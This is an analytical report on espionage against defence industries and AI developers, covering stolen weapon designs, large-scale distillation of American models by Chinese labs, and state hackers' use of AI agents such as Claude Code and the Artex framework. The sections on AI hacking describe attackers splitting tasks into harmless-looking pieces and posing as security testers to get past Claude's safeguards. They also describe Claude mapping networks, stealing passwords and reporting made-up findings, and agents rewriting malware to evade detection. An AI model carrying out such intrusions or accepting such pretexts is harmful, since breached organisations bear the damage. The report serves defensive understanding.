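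One of the companies helps make at least two drone models that Ukraine uses, an ESET analyst told The Record. It also supplies makers of advanced single-rotor drones, a type North Korea is developing. Another victim makes drone software, according to SecurityWeek. ESET thinks the hackers probably wanted designs and manufacturing know-how, but it has not confirmed that they took any. They could also have wanted to know about European weapons that North Korean soldiers were facing in Russia's Kursk region.

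Chinese-speaking hackers have also attacked Taiwanese manufacturers of military drones, according to a 2024 report by the security company Trend Micro. Several victims used the same business-management software, which suggested that the hackers had broken in through its supplier. Trend Micro linked the hackers to China through their tools and working hours, which are only moderate evidence of state involvement.

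Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base*, published in February 2026, suggests that such targeting is growing and calls the attacks on the sector "relentless". Page (2026) says that companies developing new defence technologies are attracting more attention from spies. SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* notes that the targets include suppliers and individual staff as well as the main contractors. Google sells security services, and better detection could explain part of the increase in reported attacks. But the war in Ukraine has made drones much more important, so spies have very likely become more interested in them.

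None of these cases is publicly known to have involved the theft of a military AI model or of software that lets a drone recognise its target. The eight agencies say Andariel wants designs for aerial drones and autonomous underwater vehicles, but those designs may contain little or no AI. Chenguang Gong stole files on missile detection, which is close to machine vision, and on ways for fighter planes to evade heat-seeking missiles, but nobody has proved that China got them. Governments would have good reasons to keep the theft of military AI secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

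### Did the stolen designs produce better weapons?

Kidwell says the C-17 files let China reverse engineer many aircraft components and saved it much time and money. This claim comes from the office that investigated the theft, and Kidwell doesn't name any of the components. The evidence usually given is that China's Y-20 transport plane looks a lot like the C-17.

The dates weaken that evidence. China had approved a large transport aircraft by 2007. According to one of Su's emails, the hackers first got into Boeing in January 2010. The Y-20 first flew in January 2013. Its engineers had probably settled the basic layout by 2010, and they could have copied that from photographs anyway. The files would have been more useful for details that photographs don't show, such as how to test or maintain a part. Even so, the first Y-20s used old Russian engines and could carry less than a C-17.

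The F-35 comparison has a similar problem. Su emailed the translated flight test plan in May 2012, and China's FC-31 stealth fighter, which resembles the F-35, flew that October. The plan came too late to shape the aircraft, though it may have helped with the testing. American intelligence documents that *Der Spiegel* published in 2015 describe an earlier Chinese theft of F-35 radar and engine designs. Those designs might have helped more, but China could not simply have copied them, because the FC-31 has two engines and the F-35 has one.

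Jet engines are a good test of what espionage can achieve, because China has wanted better ones for decades and its spies have pursued them. China's new C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a joint venture between GE and France's Safran. Two years later, China was still testing its own replacement. Even if its spies had obtained the designs for a modern engine, they had not obtained everything needed to build one.

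Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it used to be. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years because it already had the shipyards and could adapt skills from other industries. Building a stealth fighter requires exact knowledge of materials, software and how thousands of parts affect one another. Much of that knowledge is in the habits of experienced teams, who could not write it all down. A thief who gets the drawings still needs years to build up the skills, laboratories and suppliers behind them. They cite China's J-20 fighter, which had to use Russian engines at first.

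Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh disputed parts of this argument in the same journal later that year. The argument also leaves open whether a country needs an equal copy if it can build more aircraft, or if they only have to be good enough for a war near its own coast. China has since built more than 200 J-20s and fitted newer ones with its own engines. Stolen files may have shortened that work by showing engineers which approaches would fail, and outsiders would find such help very hard to detect. Gilli and Gilli's argument is good evidence against the idea that espionage alone lets a country catch up, but weaker evidence against the claim that it saves a capable country a few years.

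A state can also use stolen data to defeat a weapon it does not intend to copy. The Navy files might help China find American submarines or protect its ships from the planned missile, and neither use would show up as a new Chinese weapon. The same may be true of the F-22 files.

North Korea is harder to judge, because it has had other help. In July 2023 it displayed two drones that looked very much like the American Global Hawk and Reaper. That was well before ESET saw the attacks in Europe, and anyone can copy a drone's shape from photographs. DroneXL (2025) reports that North Korea was building seven new drone hangars at Panghyon airbase, so it was investing in drones anyway. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that Russia was helping North Korea to produce attack drones. If those drones improve, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the improvement came from Russian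 training or stolen European designs.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) claims that South Korean designs sped up North Korea's development of submarine-launched missiles. This is more plausible, because North Korea already had missile and submarine engineers who would have known how to use the designs.

Gilli and Gilli's argument applies to an AI developer's algorithmic secrets but not to its model weights. A thief needs skilled engineers to use algorithmic secrets, just as with aircraft drawings. Weights are a finished product that anyone with enough computing power can copy and run. China's trouble with jet engines is therefore little reason to think that stolen weights would be hard to use.

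### The suppliers' weaker networks

Smaller suppliers are often the easiest way to reach a defence programme. The Navy lost the Sea Dragon files through a contractor. In another case, American prosecutors charged a group of hackers who allegedly sold access to the networks they broke into. The first victim listed was a technology and defence company with more than 400 employees.

In April 2024, South Korean police said that three North Korean groups had broken into about ten defence companies, some of which did not know until the police told them. One of the groups, Andariel, had obtained the login of someone at an outside company that maintained the servers of several defence subcontractors. The stolen login exposed the files of subcontractors that had not been careless themselves.

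Spies have also targeted large companies directly. Su's group broke into Boeing, and Xu approached an engineer at GE. It is hard to measure how often suppliers are the source of a theft, because a defence project's files are kept in many places. In Su's case, prosecutors admitted that they did not always know which company had lost a file, since several companies worked on the same aircraft. Small suppliers may also miss thefts that a large company would notice, in which case the public record understates how much is stolen from them.

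The Pentagon has responded by making suppliers prove that their security is good enough. In November 2025 it began adding cybersecurity certification requirements to its contracts, and these also apply to many subcontractors. AI developers can demand similar proof from the companies that label their data, host their code or build their data centres. They can also send those companies fewer files, because a group like Su's cannot steal documents such as the C-17 manuals from a supplier that never received them.

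## Is copying a model through its public interface espionage?

On the public evidence, copying a model through its public interface is mostly not espionage. By Anthropic's count, Chinese AI companies have collected roughly 200 million answers from its models alone, often through fake accounts and largely to train their own models. That looks more like fraud and breach of contract for commercial gain than spying, because nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese intelligence service ordered the copying or received the results. Some of it may still be trade-secret theft.

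### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer writes many prompts, sends them to another AI model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to give those answers.

Suppose the prompt is "Pens cost $2 for three. How much do twelve cost?" and the teacher answers "Twelve pens make four groups of three, and four times $2 is $8." The student, a weaker model, tends to multiply 12 by 2 and answer $24. Training goes through the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss:

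L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the student assigns the word "four" a probability of 5 percent, that word adds about 3.0 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 60 percent through training reduces that to about 0.5. After training on thousands of such answers, the student should also be able to calculate what thirty eggs cost at $3 for six, although it was never trained on that question.

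Distillation is common and often legitimate. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation, but both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

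According to CNAS, a teacher model can also clean the student model's training data or grade its attempts at hard problems. With grading, the student improves without copying any of the teacher's sentences, because training reinforces the student's own attempts that the teacher marked correct.

### What the student gets

The student can pick up the skills that the prompts require, such as fixing code or using software tools. It learns more if it is also trained on the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. American developers often hide this reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful ones on a larger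 scale.

The student has its own weights rather than a copy of the teacher's, and it may differ in size and architecture. Its developer still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. The answers also don't show how the teacher's developer cleaned its data or designed its training. Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of building a model but can't be used to steal one outright.

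Anthropic says a distilled model doesn't inherit the safeguards of the model it was copied from. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when its training answers contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything, but Anthropic gives no figures and has an interest in persuading governments to act.

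### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, soon after the Chinese company released its R1 model, but declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence. It gave more detail in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, in which it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees disguising where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

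Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. On 10 September it published much larger figures and named four more companies.

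| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
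| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | |
| SenseTime | | Not stated | |

The Alibaba figure works out to about 1.6 million exchanges a day, which is consistent with the peak Anthropic reports of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) repeats the total but doesn't independently confirm it, since outsiders can't see Anthropic's logs.

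The figures are also a better measure of how heavily the companies used Claude than of how much their models learned, because an exchange is not the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

The White House joined in on 23 April 2026, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agency heads a memorandum. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to share intelligence with American AI companies. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from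 variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

### The market for access

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there buy it from resellers known as transfer stations. These resellers open accounts under false names, sometimes with stolen payment cards, and forward customers' requests through servers abroad, often in Hong Kong or Singapore. They operate fairly openly. CNAS found that the leading Claude reseller on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales, and that a service called CloseAI listed the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. Many customers only want help with code or translation, and their requests make it harder to spot the ones meant to copy the model.

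Some resellers save and sell their customers' conversations, so a developer can distil Claude without sending it any prompts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as their own models' work. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the replies for training.

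Banning accounts has not stopped the distillers for long. When Anthropic shut down a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. The three US agencies suggest giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers, but some of the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect this, according to CyberInsider. Paying customers whom a developer wrongly suspected would also get worse answers.

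### Problems with the advisory's dates

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when at most three of the 12 were available: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August.

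Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain some of this. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May version of R1, and GPT-5 to V3.2. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out at the end of September, after the agencies' own end date of mid-2025. The agencies may have combined several campaigns into one. They labelled the advisory version 1.0 and do not appear to have published a correction.

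The mistake matters because the agencies also use distillation to dispute DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million. That figure is for the original V3, which DeepSeek could not have trained on most of the listed models. (DeepSeek's V3 paper said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.) The list also omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 rivalled. Better evidence about the original models comes from Microsoft. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024.

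The Moonshot allegations have smaller problems. One of the models listed, GPT-oss-20b, is free for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need to get around any restrictions to use it. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's report two days later mentions Fable in only one distillation case, an unsuccessful attempt by Zhipu. The advisory's lists are an unreliable guide to which model learned from which, though OpenAI and Anthropic have their own evidence against DeepSeek and Moonshot.

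### What part did the Chinese government play?

The three agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of about 55 to 80 percent. Chinese officials could also have known about the distillation without directing it, for example by reading about it in newspapers after January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic told Fox News that it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the campaigns.

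Some news reports went further than the White House. Axios wrote that the administration had accused "China-backed actors", but the memorandum's wording, as CNAS quotes it, is "foreign entities, principally based in China". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes these entities as "cracking into" American networks. But the passage quoted by Asia Times describes proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), neither of which involves breaking into a network.

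CNAS suggests that the companies may have coordinated, because the three that Anthropic named in February used similar methods. But they could instead have used the same resellers. Anthropic later found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts that Alibaba used. CNAS also points out that some of the resellers' traffic crosses the networks of state-linked Chinese telecoms, which must cooperate with the security services. This could let the state read the traffic, but it doesn't show that the state arranged it.

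The best evidence against state direction is that the companies forwarded their customers' sensitive requests to Anthropic. Moonshot passed on surveillance data, including data from cameras outside PLA facilities, from a user Anthropic considers likely affiliated with the PLA. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for Chinese police. An intelligence service running these operations would be unlikely to let an American company see that material.

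The Chinese state can still benefit from the results. Just Security cites dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But the PLA can download those models like anyone else, so its use of them is weak evidence of why DeepSeek distilled American models.

### What Beijing and the companies say

On 9 September the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the American accusations unfounded and credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). The same day, the commerce ministry instead defended distillation as a "neutral technical means" that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The commerce ministry thus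 came close to conceding that Chinese companies use distillation.

Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the foreign ministry addressed none of the allegations about particular companies, and that no company was publicly known to have rebutted them by 10 September. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in a 2025 *Nature* paper, saying that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it collected contained many of them. That may well be true of the original V3, but it doesn't address Anthropic's claims about 2026.

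The commerce ministry also accused the United States of double standards, because some American companies have distilled Chinese models. But the ministry described China's open-source models as open to companies everywhere, including American ones, while Anthropic gave the Chinese companies no such permission.

A better argument is that American developers trained their models on other people's work without asking. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February accusations by calling it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". In 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts. The settlement shows that such lawsuits can work. It also shows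 that Musk's criticism of Anthropic is fair, but that criticism has little bearing on whether the Chinese companies broke the law.

### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and considers their scientists "genuinely innovative".

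The evidence that distillation helps is fairly good. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not put so much effort into something that didn't help. But this doesn't show that distillation matters more than the companies' own research. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not put a precise number on them.

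CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, and says that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens thought to make up R1's fine-tuning data. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of those exchanges. At average length, they would have contained about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data. The comparison is much stronger for the summer of 2026, when DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks would have contained more than 100 billion tokens at the same average length.

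A proper test of how much a student model gained from distillation would involve training it twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* suggests looking for the teacher's language patterns in the student's writing. That could help show that distillation took place, but not how much the student gained from it. Any model may also have picked up those patterns by accident, because the web is now full of AI-written text.

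Distillation was probably a real help with coding and tool use by 2026, but the public evidence doesn't support calling it the core of China's AI development. Toner warns that concentrating on distillation could draw resources away from stopping hackers and insiders, and that strict access controls would hinder legitimate customers. Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip export controls more important, because distilling on this scale also takes advanced chips. It has long supported those export controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors.

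### What the law says

Using a model's answers to train a competing model violates the developer's terms of service, which is a breach of contract rather than a crime. Using fake accounts to do it is more serious. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, so breaking a website's rules may not be enough for a conviction. Using a stolen login is much closer to what Congress meant to ban.

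It is unclear whether distillation can be trade-secret theft. An answer that any customer can buy is hard to call a secret, and US trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, though not obtaining secrets by misrepresentation. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a database of insurance quotes through a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Claude's hidden reasoning is easier to call a trade secret than its answers, because Anthropic takes steps to conceal it. US copyright law is little help, because it doesn't protect text that no human wrote.

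Economic espionage would be even harder to prove, because prosecutors would also have to show that the accused intended or knew that the copying would benefit a foreign government. The judge in Linwei Ding's case found this unproven.

Sanctions don't require a criminal trial. In April 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would create a public list of companies that copy models this way and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Commerce Department can already restrict exports to a company by putting it on the Entity List. But CNAS notes that the department doesn't currently treat answering prompts over the internet as an export, so a listing may not bar American developers from serving the company. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but in June 2026 Zhipu was still collecting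 Claude's reasoning by rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts.

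## How much has AI improved these states' hacking?

Chinese state hackers have used both American and Chinese AI models to break into foreign networks, and North Korea's hackers use AI in most of what they do. AI has let them work faster and attack more targets at once. The evidence that it has made them more skilled or harder to detect is weaker. Most of the figures come from companies that sell AI or security products, and those companies rarely compare the same hackers with and without AI.

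### The campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

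The hackers chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude the work in small pieces, each of which looked harmless on its own. They also told Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive testing. Copies of Claude then used software tools to carry out long chains of steps with little supervision. They mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes.

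Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. This doesn't measure how much Claude helped, because the group might have broken into the same organisations by hand. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded, and *Chinese cyberespionage campaign targeted roughly 30 companies, foreign governments, Anthropic says* (2025) puts the number at four at most. CyberScoop mistakenly wrote that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, which is roughly the number they targeted.

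Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

Outside experts criticised the report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that Anthropic gave other companies no technical traces to search for in their own networks. The complaint was fair, and without such evidence outsiders also couldn't check the attribution to China. Anthropic also had to correct its online summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second when the true rate was often several per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the story served people who wanted regulation to favour their own companies. China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

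Dan Tentler, a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time. He seems to have misread the figure, which doesn't measure how often Claude obeyed. In *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, other researchers said that agents still needed human help with long tasks and were not much better than decades-old automated hacking tools. Agents have since carried out many more intrusions, which largely answers that objection. The public evidence that GTG-1002 worked for China is still thin.

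### Artex and the breaches of US agencies

In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* still described hackers' use of agents as experimental and limited by unreliability. By September, Anthropic had found every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, working the way GTG-1002 had. Free software made this easier by providing the tools that GTG-1002 had to build around the model.

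The best known of these programs is Artex, which a Chinese engineer published on 26 July 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* identified the engineer as Li Puhua, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Li said Artex was for learning, research and authorised security testing. He withdrew it on 8 October after hackers had used it in attacks, but by then many people had copies.

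Artex has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. Attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The FBI says these models showed no observable safeguards when users described the work as security testing. Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, but no American developer can ban a hacker from DeepSeek.

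The most detailed public evidence of Artex in Chinese espionage is CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Starting on 17 October, a Chinese state group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used Artex against more than 200 organisations. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents and 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the hackers had breached nine organisations. A human operator instructed the agents and intervened to redirect them.

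CrowdStrike recovered the agents' transcripts because the hackers' control server sometimes exposed them. The transcripts are much better evidence than what Anthropic published about GTG-1002. However, Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) noted that no government or victim had been cited as confirming the findings.

On 4 December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China had probably used the AI tool Artex to breach several US government networks. Officials were "quite confident" that China-linked hackers had entered a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Some officials and experts thought the hackers had probably also breached the FBI's National Crime Information Center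 and the Agriculture Department.

The evidence suggests the CIA breach was less serious than some headlines make it sound. The system was unclassified, and it wasn't clear how significant any of the breaches were, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). The attribution to China-linked hackers comes mainly from unnamed officials. Beijing routinely denies such accusations, and its embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to this one, according to *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026).

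The next day the FBI issued a public notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), about recent attacks on government, law enforcement and other organisations. The FBI confirmed that hackers had used Artex and similar tools, but it did not blame any country. Despite the words "Super Intelligence" in the title, the notice describes ordinary AI agents.

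### North Korea's own tools

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, the North Korean group that spies on foreign policy experts, had set up AI models on its own machines. Deccan Chronicle's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) says Genians also found software for turning speech into text, writing code, building agents and searching documents with a model.

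With these tools, Kimsuky could analyse stolen documents without showing them to an outside AI company, which might notice the activity and ban the account. This would help a group that steals a lot of email, because someone has to find the valuable messages, as i-Soon's staff knew. Genians' discovery is evidence of what Kimsuky was preparing to do, but weaker evidence of what it had achieved.

In October 2026 Microsoft ranked eight North Korean groups by how far they had adopted AI. IntelFusions gives the results.

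| Stage of adoption, highest first | Groups |
|---|---|
| Operationalised | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet |
| Emerging | None |

The top-ranked of the eight groups use AI throughout their operations. They include Jade Sleet, which uses fake recruiters, and Jasper Sleet, which uses fake employees. But Microsoft found that people still directed the work and that AI mainly helped them pursue their old goals faster. Kimsuky, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, ranked last, although Genians had found it building its own AI system. Microsoft may see less of a group's AI use when the group runs models on its own machines.

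The ranking measures how much the groups use AI, not how much more they steal with its help. Its most concrete evidence is more than 100 PDF files that Onyx Sleet made in August and September to trick South Koreans. Each file had details chosen for its target, and the creation times show that the group produced dozens within minutes. Microsoft has also seen Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet using Artex since late October, about three months after its release.

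The value of North Korea's thefts is a poor measure of how much AI has improved its hacking. A single theft, from Binance, makes up most of the 2026 total, and public evidence doesn't show how much AI contributed to it.

### Speed

Speed is the best-measured gain. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure found that in September 2026 an Artex agent took about 12 minutes to go from first access to full control of a system, according to Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026). According to the FBI's November alert, which uses Microsoft's figure, some Artex intrusions reached privileged access within three hours.

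In another case, attackers planned, built and ran a campaign to steal passwords and access keys in under six hours, and collected more than 23,800 of them. Google described the case in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). Neither this case nor the Dutch one has been publicly linked to China or North Korea, but Chinese hackers use the same kinds of tools.

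These times don't show how much faster AI made the attackers, because skilled people can also be quick. In 2024 CrowdStrike saw a criminal move from one computer in a victim's network to another in 51 seconds. The more important change is probably that agents can keep working quickly for hours, on several networks at once.

### Scale

CrowdStrike traced attacks on organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days to a single Artex control server. It concluded that the software let a small team pursue more targets than it could have manually. But Vapor Panda had only nine confirmed break-ins among more than 200 targets, a success rate of under 5 percent, compared with about 13 percent for GTG-1002 if it succeeded four times. Vapor Panda's true rate may be higher, since successes are harder to count than attempts and CrowdStrike might have missed some.

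Reported numbers can easily mislead, as in an attack through the software supplier ConnectWise. The Chinese group Storm-0940 used the AI penetration-testing tool Artex in the attack and gained privileged access to some networks, according to *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026). One version of the FBI's alert said the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 of ConnectWise's customers, but the version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins".

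### Skill

Claims that AI reduces the skill needed for hacking are mostly assertions. The FBI says Artex lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks, and Anthropic says sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. Neither has published a test of how much these tools improve a novice hacker's performance.

The best Chinese teams probably gain the least, because they could already do most of what AI agents do. AI should help weaker contractors more. Claude wrote working attack code for GTG-1002, for example, while the contractor i-Soon seemed unable to write its own. A model can also help hackers decide what to steal, as Su Bin did for the officers who broke into Boeing. At one technology company, GTG-1002 had Claude search the databases and pick out the proprietary information. Claude would be less reliable than Su at this, because it tends to report discoveries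 it has made up.

These gains could grow as hackers get better models. Anthropic found attackers using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus between December 2025 and August 2026, but found no hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which it says have extra safeguards.

Chinese hackers can still steal a lot without new skills. In October 2026, agencies from seven countries warned about hackers who work with Integrity Technology Group, the Beijing company behind a large network of hijacked devices. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) describes ordinary scanning programs, guessed passwords and manual work, and lists eight software flaws, the oldest from 2014.

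### Concealment

AI can both hide hackers and expose them. Google reported in September 2026 that hackers linked to China were installing AI models on cloud networks they had breached, which made their activity harder to detect. An outside AI company can't monitor a model run this way, and the victim's security staff won't see requests going to an unfamiliar AI service. Google's finding is evidence that hackers use this method, but it doesn't show how much longer they stay hidden as a result.

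Hackers can also use AI to help their malware avoid detection. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rewrite the malware until they no longer did. A Chinese or North Korean group could do the same. Anthropic adds that investigators can no longer treat sophisticated work as a sign that a state is responsible, which makes attribution harder.

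But agents generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect. The Dutch institute recorded more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts in the September intrusion, and called the activity easy to detect. Artex's traffic sometimes contains the word "artex", according to the FBI. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds hacking tools, said that attackers who move very fast are "trading off on stealth". This is a serious drawback for spies who want to read a company's email for a year, as the users of Brickstorm did. Such spies might use agents to get in quickly and then work slowly by hand. Anthropic thinks GTG-1002 did something similar, passing its access to other teams after the first intrusion.

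### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, read logs and investigate break-ins. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002, and the company argues that this kind of use justifies continuing to release such models. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* says AI speeds up investigations. Both companies sell AI, and neither gives a figure comparable with the attackers' gains.

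Defenders have one clear advantage, which is that they can test their own networks as often as they like before an attack. Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, so finding and fixing those flaws would stop many of its attacks. Ordinary security software also helps. It blocked some attempts by Artex agents to reach the servers that control accounts across a network, the FBI's November alert says. Vapor Panda told its agents to avoid computers that ran CrowdStrike's software. (CrowdStrike reported this itself, and it is good advertising.)

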